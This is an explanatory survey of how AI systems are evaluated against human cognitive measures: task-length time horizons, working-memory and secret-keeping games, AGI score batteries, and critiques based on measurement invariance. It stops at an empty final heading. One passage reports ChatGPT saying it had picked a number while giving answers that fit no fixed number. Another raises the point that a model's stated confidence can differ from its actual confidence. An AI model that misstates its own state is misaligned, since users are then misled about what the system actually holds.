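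One family of models, Pythia, was an exception to this pattern, because its gap hardly changed with size. The gap also did not shrink reliably on trick questions such as "A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat?" (The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50.) Guessing may explain part of the gap on the digit matrices, because a model can pick the right answer from a list by chance. The grammar test avoids this problem, since both versions have two options.

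These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest models of 2026 have no trouble understanding such questions. Comparing probabilities is still useful for small models, but it requires access to the probabilities, which Hu and Frank lacked for closed models.

### Task length in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also studies how success falls as tasks get longer, but it measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against human time, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

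The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Before its November 2026 update, METR's plot showed horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. It includes *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities AI research depends on are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A ten-hour horizon would mean that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks of this kind that take people ten hours. It would not mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in that time.

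The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

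Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

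The horizon is a good summary of how much work of a certain kind a model can complete, but it gives little information about which abilities the model uses. At one move per second, a person who knows the method needs 68 minutes to solve the twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi. Finding an obscure bug might take as long, but the two tasks have almost nothing else in common. ADeLe, a system for rating what tasks require, rates the volume of work on a separate scale. A longer horizon could mean that a model plans better, knows more or makes fewer slips. If errors are equally likely at every step, halving the error rate would double the horizon without any improvement in planning.

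Test conditions also affect measured time horizons. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without a written reasoning trace and estimated GPT-5.5's time horizon at about three minutes. That study used different tasks from METR's, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

A long horizon on checkable tasks does not guarantee good judgement either. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update also included more open-ended work. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

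## Tests of working memory and lasting memory

A system that works on a task for hours has to keep track of what it has found out and what it still has to do. Psychologists divide this ability in people into several kinds of memory. Someone baking a cake uses working memory to keep count of the cups of flour while measuring the next one. Semantic memory holds facts, such as what baking powder does, and episodic memory holds events, such as burning a cake last Sunday. Procedural memory holds skills, such as cracking an egg. Prospective memory is remembering to do something later, such as turning off the oven.

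*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that some patients with brain damage lose working memory but keep other kinds of memory, while others show the reverse.

### Where an AI system can keep information

An AI system has four main places to keep information, and they don't line up with the human kinds of memory.

| Place | What it can hold | How long it lasts |
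|---|---|---|
| Weights | Facts and skills from training | Until the developer changes the model |
| Context window | Instructions, the conversation and sometimes earlier reasoning | Until the conversation ends or the harness drops the text |
| Activations | Results of processing the text so far | While the model is working, or a little longer if the provider caches them |
| External notes | Anything the model or its harness saves | Until someone deletes them |

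A model's weights hold both facts and skills, so semantic and procedural memory are stored in the same place. The context window can hold a half-finished sum, a disagreement from two hours ago and an instruction to end by mentioning the deadline, which in a person would involve working, episodic and prospective memory respectively. The same fact can be in the weights, the context window and the model's notes at once, and a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used.

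A model's activations are an imperfect counterpart of human working memory, which depends on the continuing activity of neurons. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the weights and the text so far completely determine the activations a model caches, so the model can compute them again if the provider deletes them. They therefore can't preserve a random choice that the model never wrote down.

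### The n-back task

Psychologists often measure working memory with the n-back task. Letters appear one at a time, and the subject must report when the current letter is the same as the one *n* steps earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters k, t, k, t, t, the third and fourth letters are matches. The fifth is not, because the letter two steps earlier was k. The subject has to remember the last two letters in order and update them with every new letter.

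Accuracy is a poor measure of performance here. In a typical sequence of 24 letters, 8 are matches and 16 are not, so someone who never reports a match is right 67% of the time. Researchers therefore use a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the proportion of matches that the subject reports, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of non-matches that the subject wrongly reports as matches. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Here are four made-up subjects:

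| Subject | Hits (of 8) | False alarms (of 16) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 2 | 83% | 1.82 |
| Less careful | 5 | 4 | 71% | 0.99 |
| Quick to report a match | 7 | 8 | 63% | 1.15 |
| Guessing | 4 | 8 | 50% | 0 |

For the careful subject, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.125) is −1.15, so d′ is 1.82. The subject who is quick to report a match has lower accuracy than the less careful one but a higher d′, because d′ measures the ability to tell matches from non-matches separately from a general readiness to say "match".

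Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, using 50 sequences each of 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. The model's d′ fell steadily to around 1 at 3-back, where people's performance also typically drops sharply. Gong and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had a working memory limit "strikingly similar to that of humans", and suggested that the underlying mechanisms might be similar too.

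The limit of three depends on the format of the task and on Gong and colleagues' decision to count a d′ of about 1 as the end of a model's capacity. When they surrounded each letter with a few symbols such as # and %, and told the model to ignore the symbols, d′ was not significantly above 1 even at 1-back. By the same criterion, the model could barely remember one letter. They compare this to the effect of distraction on people, but a few symbols would hardly make a person forget the previous letter. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, but they didn't test it beyond 3-back because of the cost.

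### A small memory or the wrong task?

It is odd that GPT-3.5 seemed to run out of room after three letters, because all the letters were still in its context window. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that weak models were doing a different task from the one they were given. They used the same letter sequences but had the models name both letters they were comparing, as in "h and z are different". Unlike a bare "match" or "no match", this shows which earlier letter the model picked. The table gives the percentage of correct picks for four of their eight models.

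| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen's mistakes were systematic. It kept naming the letter one step back, even when it was told to do 2-back or 3-back and shown a full worked example. In another version of the test, Hu and Lewis corrected it after each of ten short practice sequences, but it never got two sequences in a row right. If a person did this, a psychologist would conclude that they had misunderstood the instructions.

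A memory with room for only one letter would produce the same mistakes. But when Hu and Lewis asked the models to list the most recent letters before each answer, even the weakest model improved greatly, so the models could evidently retrieve the earlier letters. People would not have time to recite a list between letters, so scores on this version can't be compared with human scores.

Gemma 2 27B, which scored about as well as GPT-3.5, began by doing 2-back correctly but drifted into 1-back about halfway through the sequence. The drift got worse when Hu and Lewis filled the model's history with 1-back answers. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that models without reasoning traces continue a pattern of earlier errors. Hu and Lewis did their detailed analysis on Gemma, so the evidence about GPT-3.5 is more indirect.

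Losing track of the task may itself be a failure of working memory. According to one influential theory, which Gong and colleagues discuss, people's working memory is limited less by storage than by their ability to stay focused on what matters despite interference. By that theory, Gemma's drift is close to what the n-back task should detect. Hu and Lewis therefore have a strong case against a storage limit of three letters, but a weaker one against a broader problem with working memory in these models.

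Llama 3.1 70B still named the right letter 57% of the time at 10-back, and 72% when the prompt began with worked examples of all the easier versions. Gong and Zhang proposed in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* that the limit comes from the models' attention mechanism. Llama also relies on attention, so attention can't impose a fixed limit of about three letters. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest systems of 2026 keep track of far more information than 24 letters when they do a day's worth of software work.

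### Fifty digits and a simple card game

The n-back task is one of several tests of working memory, so de Langis and colleagues gave six open models a fuller set, using 30 wordings of the instructions. In the simplest test, the subject repeats a list of digits. People manage about 7, while all six models repeated 50 almost without error. Repeating digits backwards was harder. People manage about 5, and the models' accuracy with 15 digits ranged from 0% for Qwen2-7B to 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. In a third test, the subject checks sums while remembering a separate list of numbers. The models scored between 92% and 99%, compared with about 53% for people.

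Digit-recall tests measure different things in people and in models. A person hears each digit once and has to keep it in mind, while a model can copy the digits from its context window, so repeating 50 digits is closer to a test of copying for a model.

In people, a larger working memory tends to go with better scores on other tests of mental control. De Langis and colleagues used two such tests. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the subject sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and has to work out the rule from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect". The rule changes without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right. The six models got between 12% and 32% with instructions like those given to people, and spelling out a strategy raised the best score only to 52%. In the flanker task, the subject responds to the middle letter of a row, such as the C in BBCBB, and ignores its neighbours.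 When the neighbours called for the opposite response, the models were right about 40% to 60% of the time, compared with at least 93% for people.

The human figures come from earlier studies, and six models are too few to say much about correlations. Still, the combination of scores would be very strange in a person, since we would not expect someone who could repeat 50 digits to fail at sorting cards by colour.

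Letting models write out their reasoning removed most of their difficulty with the flanker task. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47% to 91% on the harder rows, though reasoning models often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens for a decision that takes a person under half a second. Reasoning helped much less with card sorting, where the best reasoning model reached only 53%. These were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe the leading systems of late 2026.

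### Asking a model to think of a number

If a model can pass a memory test by copying from its context window, researchers can instead ask it to remember something that isn't in the window. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a standard reply confirming that the model had chosen one, they asked whether it was a particular number, such as 4. They asked about each number in 200 separate conversations.

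An honest player who has picked one of ten numbers will say yes to that number and no to the other nine. The pick may vary between conversations, but the ten proportions of yes answers should add up to 1. For example, if a player picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the rest, the proportions are 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 3 and zero for every other number.

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. These models answered that they had a number, then answered no to almost every possibility. A few totals came close to 1, including 1.085 for one version of GPT-4o, but that was probably a coincidence. The same model's total was 2.18 when it chose from three numbers and 0.08 when it chose from 20.

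A total of 1 would not prove that a model had picked a number. A model also gets a total of 1 if it says yes at random a tenth of the time, or if it always says yes to 7 and no to everything else. GPT-4o came close to the second pattern when the researchers made its output less random. It said yes to 7 in about 90% of conversations, and its total was 0.985. A model that always says yes to 7 answers consistently without having to remember anything between turns, because it can arrive at 7 again each time.

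Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, for instance by implying that the object was both larger than a car and smaller than a football. They attribute this mainly to the model not keeping a stable object in mind. But in a control where they told the model at every step which object to use and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the contradictions therefore probably came from bad comparisons, which better memory would not fix.

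### Hangman with private notes

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives a general argument that a model can't keep a secret in an ordinary chat. Suppose the model is hosting Hangman, the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "cap", and the player guesses t. The model should say yes if it chose "cat" and no if it chose "cap". But if it has only the visible conversation to go on, it has the same information in both cases, so its chance of saying yes is the same in both and it can't always answer correctly.

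The argument assumes that the same conversation could go with either word, so it doesn't apply to a model that always chooses "cat", or to one that always chooses 7 in the number game. It holds for any model whose choice varies from game to game, however capable the model is.

To test this, the researchers played four turns of Hangman and then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model for its word. In the others they tested five words that fitted the game so far, asking whether each one was the model's word. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. The table shows how often models passed in 50 games.

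| What the model could use | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chose | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |

The models mostly stuck to a secret when they had somewhere to write it down. Private notes worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning and took up roughly a tenth of the space. In the last row, Qwen3 32B passed 92% of the time when the harness made it update its notes every turn, but only 12% when it had to decide for itself. It had the same kind of notes both times, so much of the failure came from how it managed them.

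Notes weren't always enough. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of the time with any kind of notes, while GPT-OSS 120B reached 96%. Four existing memory systems, designed to save and retrieve what was said in a conversation, scored no higher than 14% on Hangman, where the secret word had never been said.

### ChatGPT loses its number

The problem persisted on 26 November 2026, when Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode. As host, ChatGPT had to think of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it had to say how many digits were in the right place and how many were in the number but in the wrong place. It claimed to have chosen a number in every game, but its answers always became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers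 ruled out every number except 73685. When the researchers guessed 73685, it replied that two digits were in the right place. At the end it named 34785 as its number, which contradicted five of its seven answers.

Five games in Turkish from one account are a small sample, but a single contradiction shows that the answers in that game did not all come from correctly scoring one fixed number. Consistent answers would prove much less. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that has no fixed number and, at each turn, randomly picks one that is still possible and scores the guess against it. This host never contradicts itself, and players needed an average of 5.92 guesses to beat it, the same average as against an honest host.

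A player could be sure only if the host fixed its number in a checkable way before the first guess. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a separate program choose the number and publish a coded fingerprint of it, which the player can check after the game. That would make the game fair, but the program would store the number instead of the host having to remember it.

These failures reflect how companies set up a chat more than what a model can remember. A person who had to say every thought aloud couldn't host Hangman either. Some newer systems keep a model's private reasoning between turns, so the model can retain the number if it records it there. The same change to the harness sharply raised scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Before interpreting a test of whether a model can hold a secret, a tester therefore has to find out what the harness keeps.

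### Remembering after the conversation ends

The tests described so far take place within one conversation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines memory as the ability to keep track of information over time. Its definition of episodic memory includes the order of events and where things were. A tester could test this by giving a model a long story and asking who met whom, where and when. If the story is still in the context window, though, the test is like an open-book exam. The model may have to find and combine details from hundreds of pages, which can be difficult, but it doesn't have to retain them.

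A system can remember a conversation the next day only if it has notes or its weights have changed. ChatGPT can save facts about its users and draw on past chats, and this feature was on during the Bulls and Cows games. It didn't prevent the contradictions, which is unsurprising because it is meant to personalize future conversations.

Burnell and colleagues distinguish failing to learn something from learning it and later forgetting it. A tester can separate the two in people by asking immediately and again a week later. A week's delay alone doesn't affect an AI system that keeps notes, because saved text doesn't fade, but whatever the system saves in the meantime can interfere. If a client moves from Lisbon to Oslo, the system has to find the newer address among thousands of notes and stop using the old one. Burnell and colleagues list forgetting as an ability because outdated information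 gets in the way.

A wrong answer in a later session could mean that the system never saved the fact, saved it but didn't find it, or found it but didn't use it. Testers can tell these causes apart by reading the notes and then repeating the question with the right note in the context window. They should also repeat it with the notes deleted. If the system still answers correctly, it knew or guessed the answer without them.

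Changing a model's weights after each day's work would be closer to how people learn. Burnell and colleagues write that many current systems learn only during training or from their context, and that AI should be able to keep acquiring and retaining skills. But training on new material can damage what a model has already learned, so a test of this kind of learning would have to cover old skills as well as new ones.

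### Do human categories of memory apply?

Burnell and colleagues set aside the question of mechanism. They note that most research on human memory concerns particular mechanisms in the brain, such as short-term and long-term memory, which may have no counterpart in AI. They would instead measure how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. By this standard, a system that looks up yesterday's decision in a file has remembered it. (The definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also scores long-term memory.)

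This avoids a pointless argument over whether notes count as real memory, and it suits anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a system. But Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, its score reflects how well it searches. They recommend at least giving the people in the comparison group the same tools.

Huang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They define true working memory as holding information without writing it down, so they don't count tests that leave the answer in the context window. Hu and Lewis question the category itself, arguing that researchers can't assume that language models have a human-like capacity limit, or that anyone could meaningfully measure it.

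The sceptics have the stronger argument about working memory. The concept is useful for studying people because the same limited capacity seems to affect many tasks, so a score on one test helps predict scores on others. That connection did not hold for the models that repeated 50 digits but failed at card sorting. Calling both a person's 7 digits and a model's 50 "working memory capacity" suggests that the model should be far better at reasoning, which the score does not support.

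Researchers can still measure retention as Burnell and colleagues propose, as long as they don't borrow predictions from human psychology when they interpret the results. Saying that a system "keeps a secret word for four turns when told to update its notes" helps a user predict when it will fail much better than saying it "has working memory". Researchers could also rate tasks by how much a system has to retain, for how long and with how much interference, much as ADeLe rates other demands.

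## Batteries that score AI against human abilities

Psychologists usually measure a person's abilities with a battery, a set of tests that covers many abilities. They identified those abilities largely by studying which test scores correlate. Two groups of AI researchers have recently designed batteries of this kind to measure how close AI is to matching people across the full range of cognitive abilities.

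### How correlations become abilities

Suppose several hundred people take tests of vocabulary, number series and paper folding. The correlation is 0.56 between vocabulary and number series, 0.48 between vocabulary and paper folding, and 0.42 between number series and paper folding. One explanation is that all three tests draw on the same unobserved ability. Psychologists call the strength of the link between a test and such an ability the test's loading, written λ. If the shared ability is the only thing connecting the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. The loading for vocabulary then follows from the three correlations:

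λ² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so λ = 0.8.

The same reasoning gives 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for paper folding, so vocabulary is the best measure of what the three tests have in common.

Factor analysis does this for dozens of tests at once. It looks for a few unobserved abilities, called factors, that would account for all the correlations. If two vocabulary tests correlated more strongly than their loadings on the shared ability predict, the analysis would add a narrower factor for verbal knowledge.

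A century of such work led to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes the model as three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. A version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch.

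The factors in the model describe how people differ. If everyone had the same vocabulary, a vocabulary test would correlate with nothing and no verbal factor would appear, even though everyone would still know words. It is an open question whether AI systems differ from one another in the same ways.

### Ten domains and one score

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

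*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as wide-ranging and skilled as that of a well-educated adult, and uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to make this measurable. McGrew is one of the paper's 33 authors. The paper leaves out smell, touch and movement, splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and treats speed as one domain. Each of the resulting ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

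| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
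| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; draw circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation. The suggested test for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task.

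Hendrycks and colleagues give three main reasons for testing AI this way. A fixed definition stops the meaning of AGI from shifting every time AI masters something new. Testing narrow abilities also exposes what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. A model may rely on a huge context window because it has no lasting memory, or search the web because it can't reliably recall what it learned. Finally, they compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts, so a list of those parts is more useful than another record score on a hard exam.

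*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, describes a further advantage: psychologists settled the structure before any AI system took the tests, so a company can't pass by concentrating on the domains that suit its model. But the paper also notes that the definition doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions, which is different from covering many domains.

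In August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the systems that Huang and Brockman were talking about have no official score. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the Hendrycks paper, forecast a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja wrote in a later note on the essay that newer models had increased this confidence.

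### What the total depends on

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against adding up the domain scores, because a high score in one domain can hide the absence of another. With a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), GPT-5's total would be zero, since it scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

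The score also depends on which domains are included. GPT-5 got only 3 points for speed, partly because it was slow with images and sound. Google DeepMind's framework treats speed separately because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. Leaving speed out and rescaling the rest would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%.

The score of zero for storage depends on what counts as memory. The sample questions are about a grocery list or a conversation from the day before, and a system could answer them from saved notes. But Hendrycks and colleagues write that looking facts up in a database is no substitute for lasting memory, so they would presumably not count such answers.

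Grading also involves some judgement. The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, which lets testers use the best material available and makes contamination less of a problem, but it also means that two graders can give the same model different scores. A score of 100% represents mastery of every domain, which is more than most people with a college degree could achieve. It isn't based on the results of any group of people who took the tests.

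### A profile of percentiles

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework centers on this comparison. It covers ten faculties, eight of which are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

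The testing has three stages. First, the AI system attempts many tasks for each faculty, in different formats and at different levels of difficulty. The tasks should be kept unpublished, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Third, the researchers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, and no overall score.

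Burnell and colleagues would expect a system at the 95th percentile for reasoning but the 20th for learning to struggle with at least some real work. They expect a system above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real settings. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related in people, so the true share is larger, but a typical adult has some below-average abilities.

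The case for this design is that it shows where a system is weak and how serious those weaknesses are by human standards. Burnell and colleagues describe it as a starting point. The profiles in their paper are of imaginary systems because they didn't think existing benchmarks were good enough to score real ones. The largest gaps were in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so in March 2026 they launched a public competition, with $200,000 in prizes, for tests of these five abilities.

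zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, one of the winning entries, which tests executive functions with a set of simple games. In the Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to abandon the plan. In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", but then wrote that it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

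In the Battle Games, teams have three creatures, and the player has to discover which creature beats which. Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn but kept testing the others. It settled on a plan around turn 13, just when the rules reversed, and then did not look for a new plan.

These failures are informative, and they look like the failures of planning and flexibility that the games are meant to detect. But the five people in the human comparison, who found the Battle Games easy, are far from a representative sample of adults. zxsimon also acknowledges that nobody has shown that success in these games predicts success at real work.

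### Equal scores, unequal abilities

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) want researchers to stop giving human tests to AI altogether, even with a large human sample. A heart rate monitor on a robot arm may show a number, they write, but the robot has no pulse. They argue that a human test is also designed for a particular kind of subject. Its designers chose the questions and scoring by studying how people's answers vary, so the score has its usual meaning only for subjects whose answers vary in the same way.

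Their argument uses a standard model of a test score:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score and ξ is the unobserved ability. The intercept α is the average score at an ability of zero, where zero can stand for the average person's ability. The loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and ε is random error.

A test has measurement invariance if subjects with equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. William Meredith put this formally in 1993:

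F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores, y is a level of ability and g is a group, such as women or language models. The equation means that subjects with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

In a made-up test that lacks this property, the models have seen some of the questions in training, which raises their scores, and many of the remaining questions reward something other than the ability being tested.

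| Group | α | λ | Ability of a subject who scores 70 | Ability of a subject who scores 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Models | 70 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

If we ignore random error, a person who scores 70 is two units of ability above the average person, while a model with the same score matches the average person. At an ability of 2, a person scores 70 and a model scores 80. A ten-point gain reflects one more unit of ability in a person and two in a model.

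The problems described in earlier sections change α or λ in this equation. Contamination raises α, an irrelevant task demand lowers it, and a shortcut can bring λ close to zero, so that the score hardly depends on the ability.

Researchers cannot observe ξ, so they estimate α and λ for each question in each group from the pattern of answers, then check whether the estimates match across groups. If only the loadings (λ) match, the test has a weaker property called metric invariance. The method cannot detect contamination that raises the score on every question in proportion to its loading, because the result would look exactly like greater ability.

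### A personality test for GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues use the Big Five Inventory, a personality test in which people rate how well 60 short descriptions fit them, to demonstrate the problem. One description, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, which means the trait accounts for 36% (0.60 squared) of the differences in their answers.

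GPT-4 then took the test a hundred times. The answer's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, so that trait accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the answer. Its loading on neuroticism was 0.24, so the answer was about as good a sign of neuroticism as of open-mindedness.

This is a weaker demonstration than it seems, because running one model a hundred times is more like interviewing one person a hundred times than interviewing a hundred people. The answers vary because of random sampling, and there is little reason to expect them to vary in the ways people differ. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time for 18 of the 60 descriptions. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They add that the test also lacked invariance in earlier experiments that created variation in other ways, such as telling the model to play different people.

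The other evidence is more convincing. Personality tests include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". On a scale from 1 to 5, a talkative person might answer 5 and 1. The scorer reverses the second answer, which turns 1 into 5, so the average is 5. But some models agree with both statements. If a model answers 4 to both, its scores become 4 and 2, for an average of 3. Human averages on this test lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that a model that agrees with everything has a normal personality.

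A questionnaire could still be useful if it predicted behaviour. Sühr and colleagues cite a study by Jung and colleagues (2026) that compared models' results on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related tasks. The models' rankings on the tests poorly predicted their rankings on the tasks.

zxsimon suggests using bets to measure a model's confidence, rather than relying only on its description of itself. If a right answer wins one dollar, a wrong answer loses three, and declining to answer costs nothing, then answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 75%. If a model says it is 90% sure but declines to answer, either its stated confidence differs from its actual confidence or it isn't maximizing its expected winnings.

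### Does the objection apply to abilities?

All of this evidence concerns personality and attitudes, whereas the questions on an ability test have right answers. A model can look well balanced on a personality test by agreeing with everything, but if it gives the same answer to every multiple-choice matrix problem, it will score no better than chance. So the failure of personality tests doesn't show that ability tests fail too.

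The evidence about abilities is mixed. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied factor analysis to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. As with people, models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the others, and a general factor accounted for much of this pattern. This might suggest that models also have something like general intelligence.

Models differ in size and in how much text they learned from, and both affect nearly every score. Similarly, among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite findings that many AI abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. Sühr and colleagues argue that the general factor in models may reflect little more than differences in computing power. A better test would analyse only models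 trained with similar amounts of it, just as a psychologist would compare children of the same age.

Narrower abilities seem to go together less reliably in models than in people. The models that could repeat 50 digits but not sort cards by colour are one example. Khoja and Hiscott describe another, from a visual IQ test. An IQ score is a rank among people, with 100 as the average and 130 better than about 98% of them. In late 2025, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures. Khoja and Hiscott plausibly conclude that the models had more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them. But a model's IQ score then depended on the format, and neither score gave its rank among people who took the test the same way.

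Comparisons between models can also mislead. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law can raise a model's average score substantially without improving its general intelligence.

Sühr and colleagues are right that research on people can't validate a battery for AI, but that doesn't make human tests useless for AI. A statement such as "This system did better than 80% of adults on these reasoning tasks" describes performance, and it can be true whether or not the system has anything like human reasoning. Using that result to predict how the system will do on other tasks is risky, because the decades of evidence that support such predictions are about people. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to find out how each faculty relates to real-world performance in AI. Until they do, the domain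 names in either battery are best read as labels for groups of tasks.

Sühr and colleagues would instead develop constructs specially for AI, based on how models actually differ from one another. They concede that this raises hard questions of its own, such as which models would make up a representative sample when thousands exist and many are variants of the same few. (ADeLe avoids this difficulty by rating the tasks on scales that need no population of test takers.)

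### What a human test takes for granted

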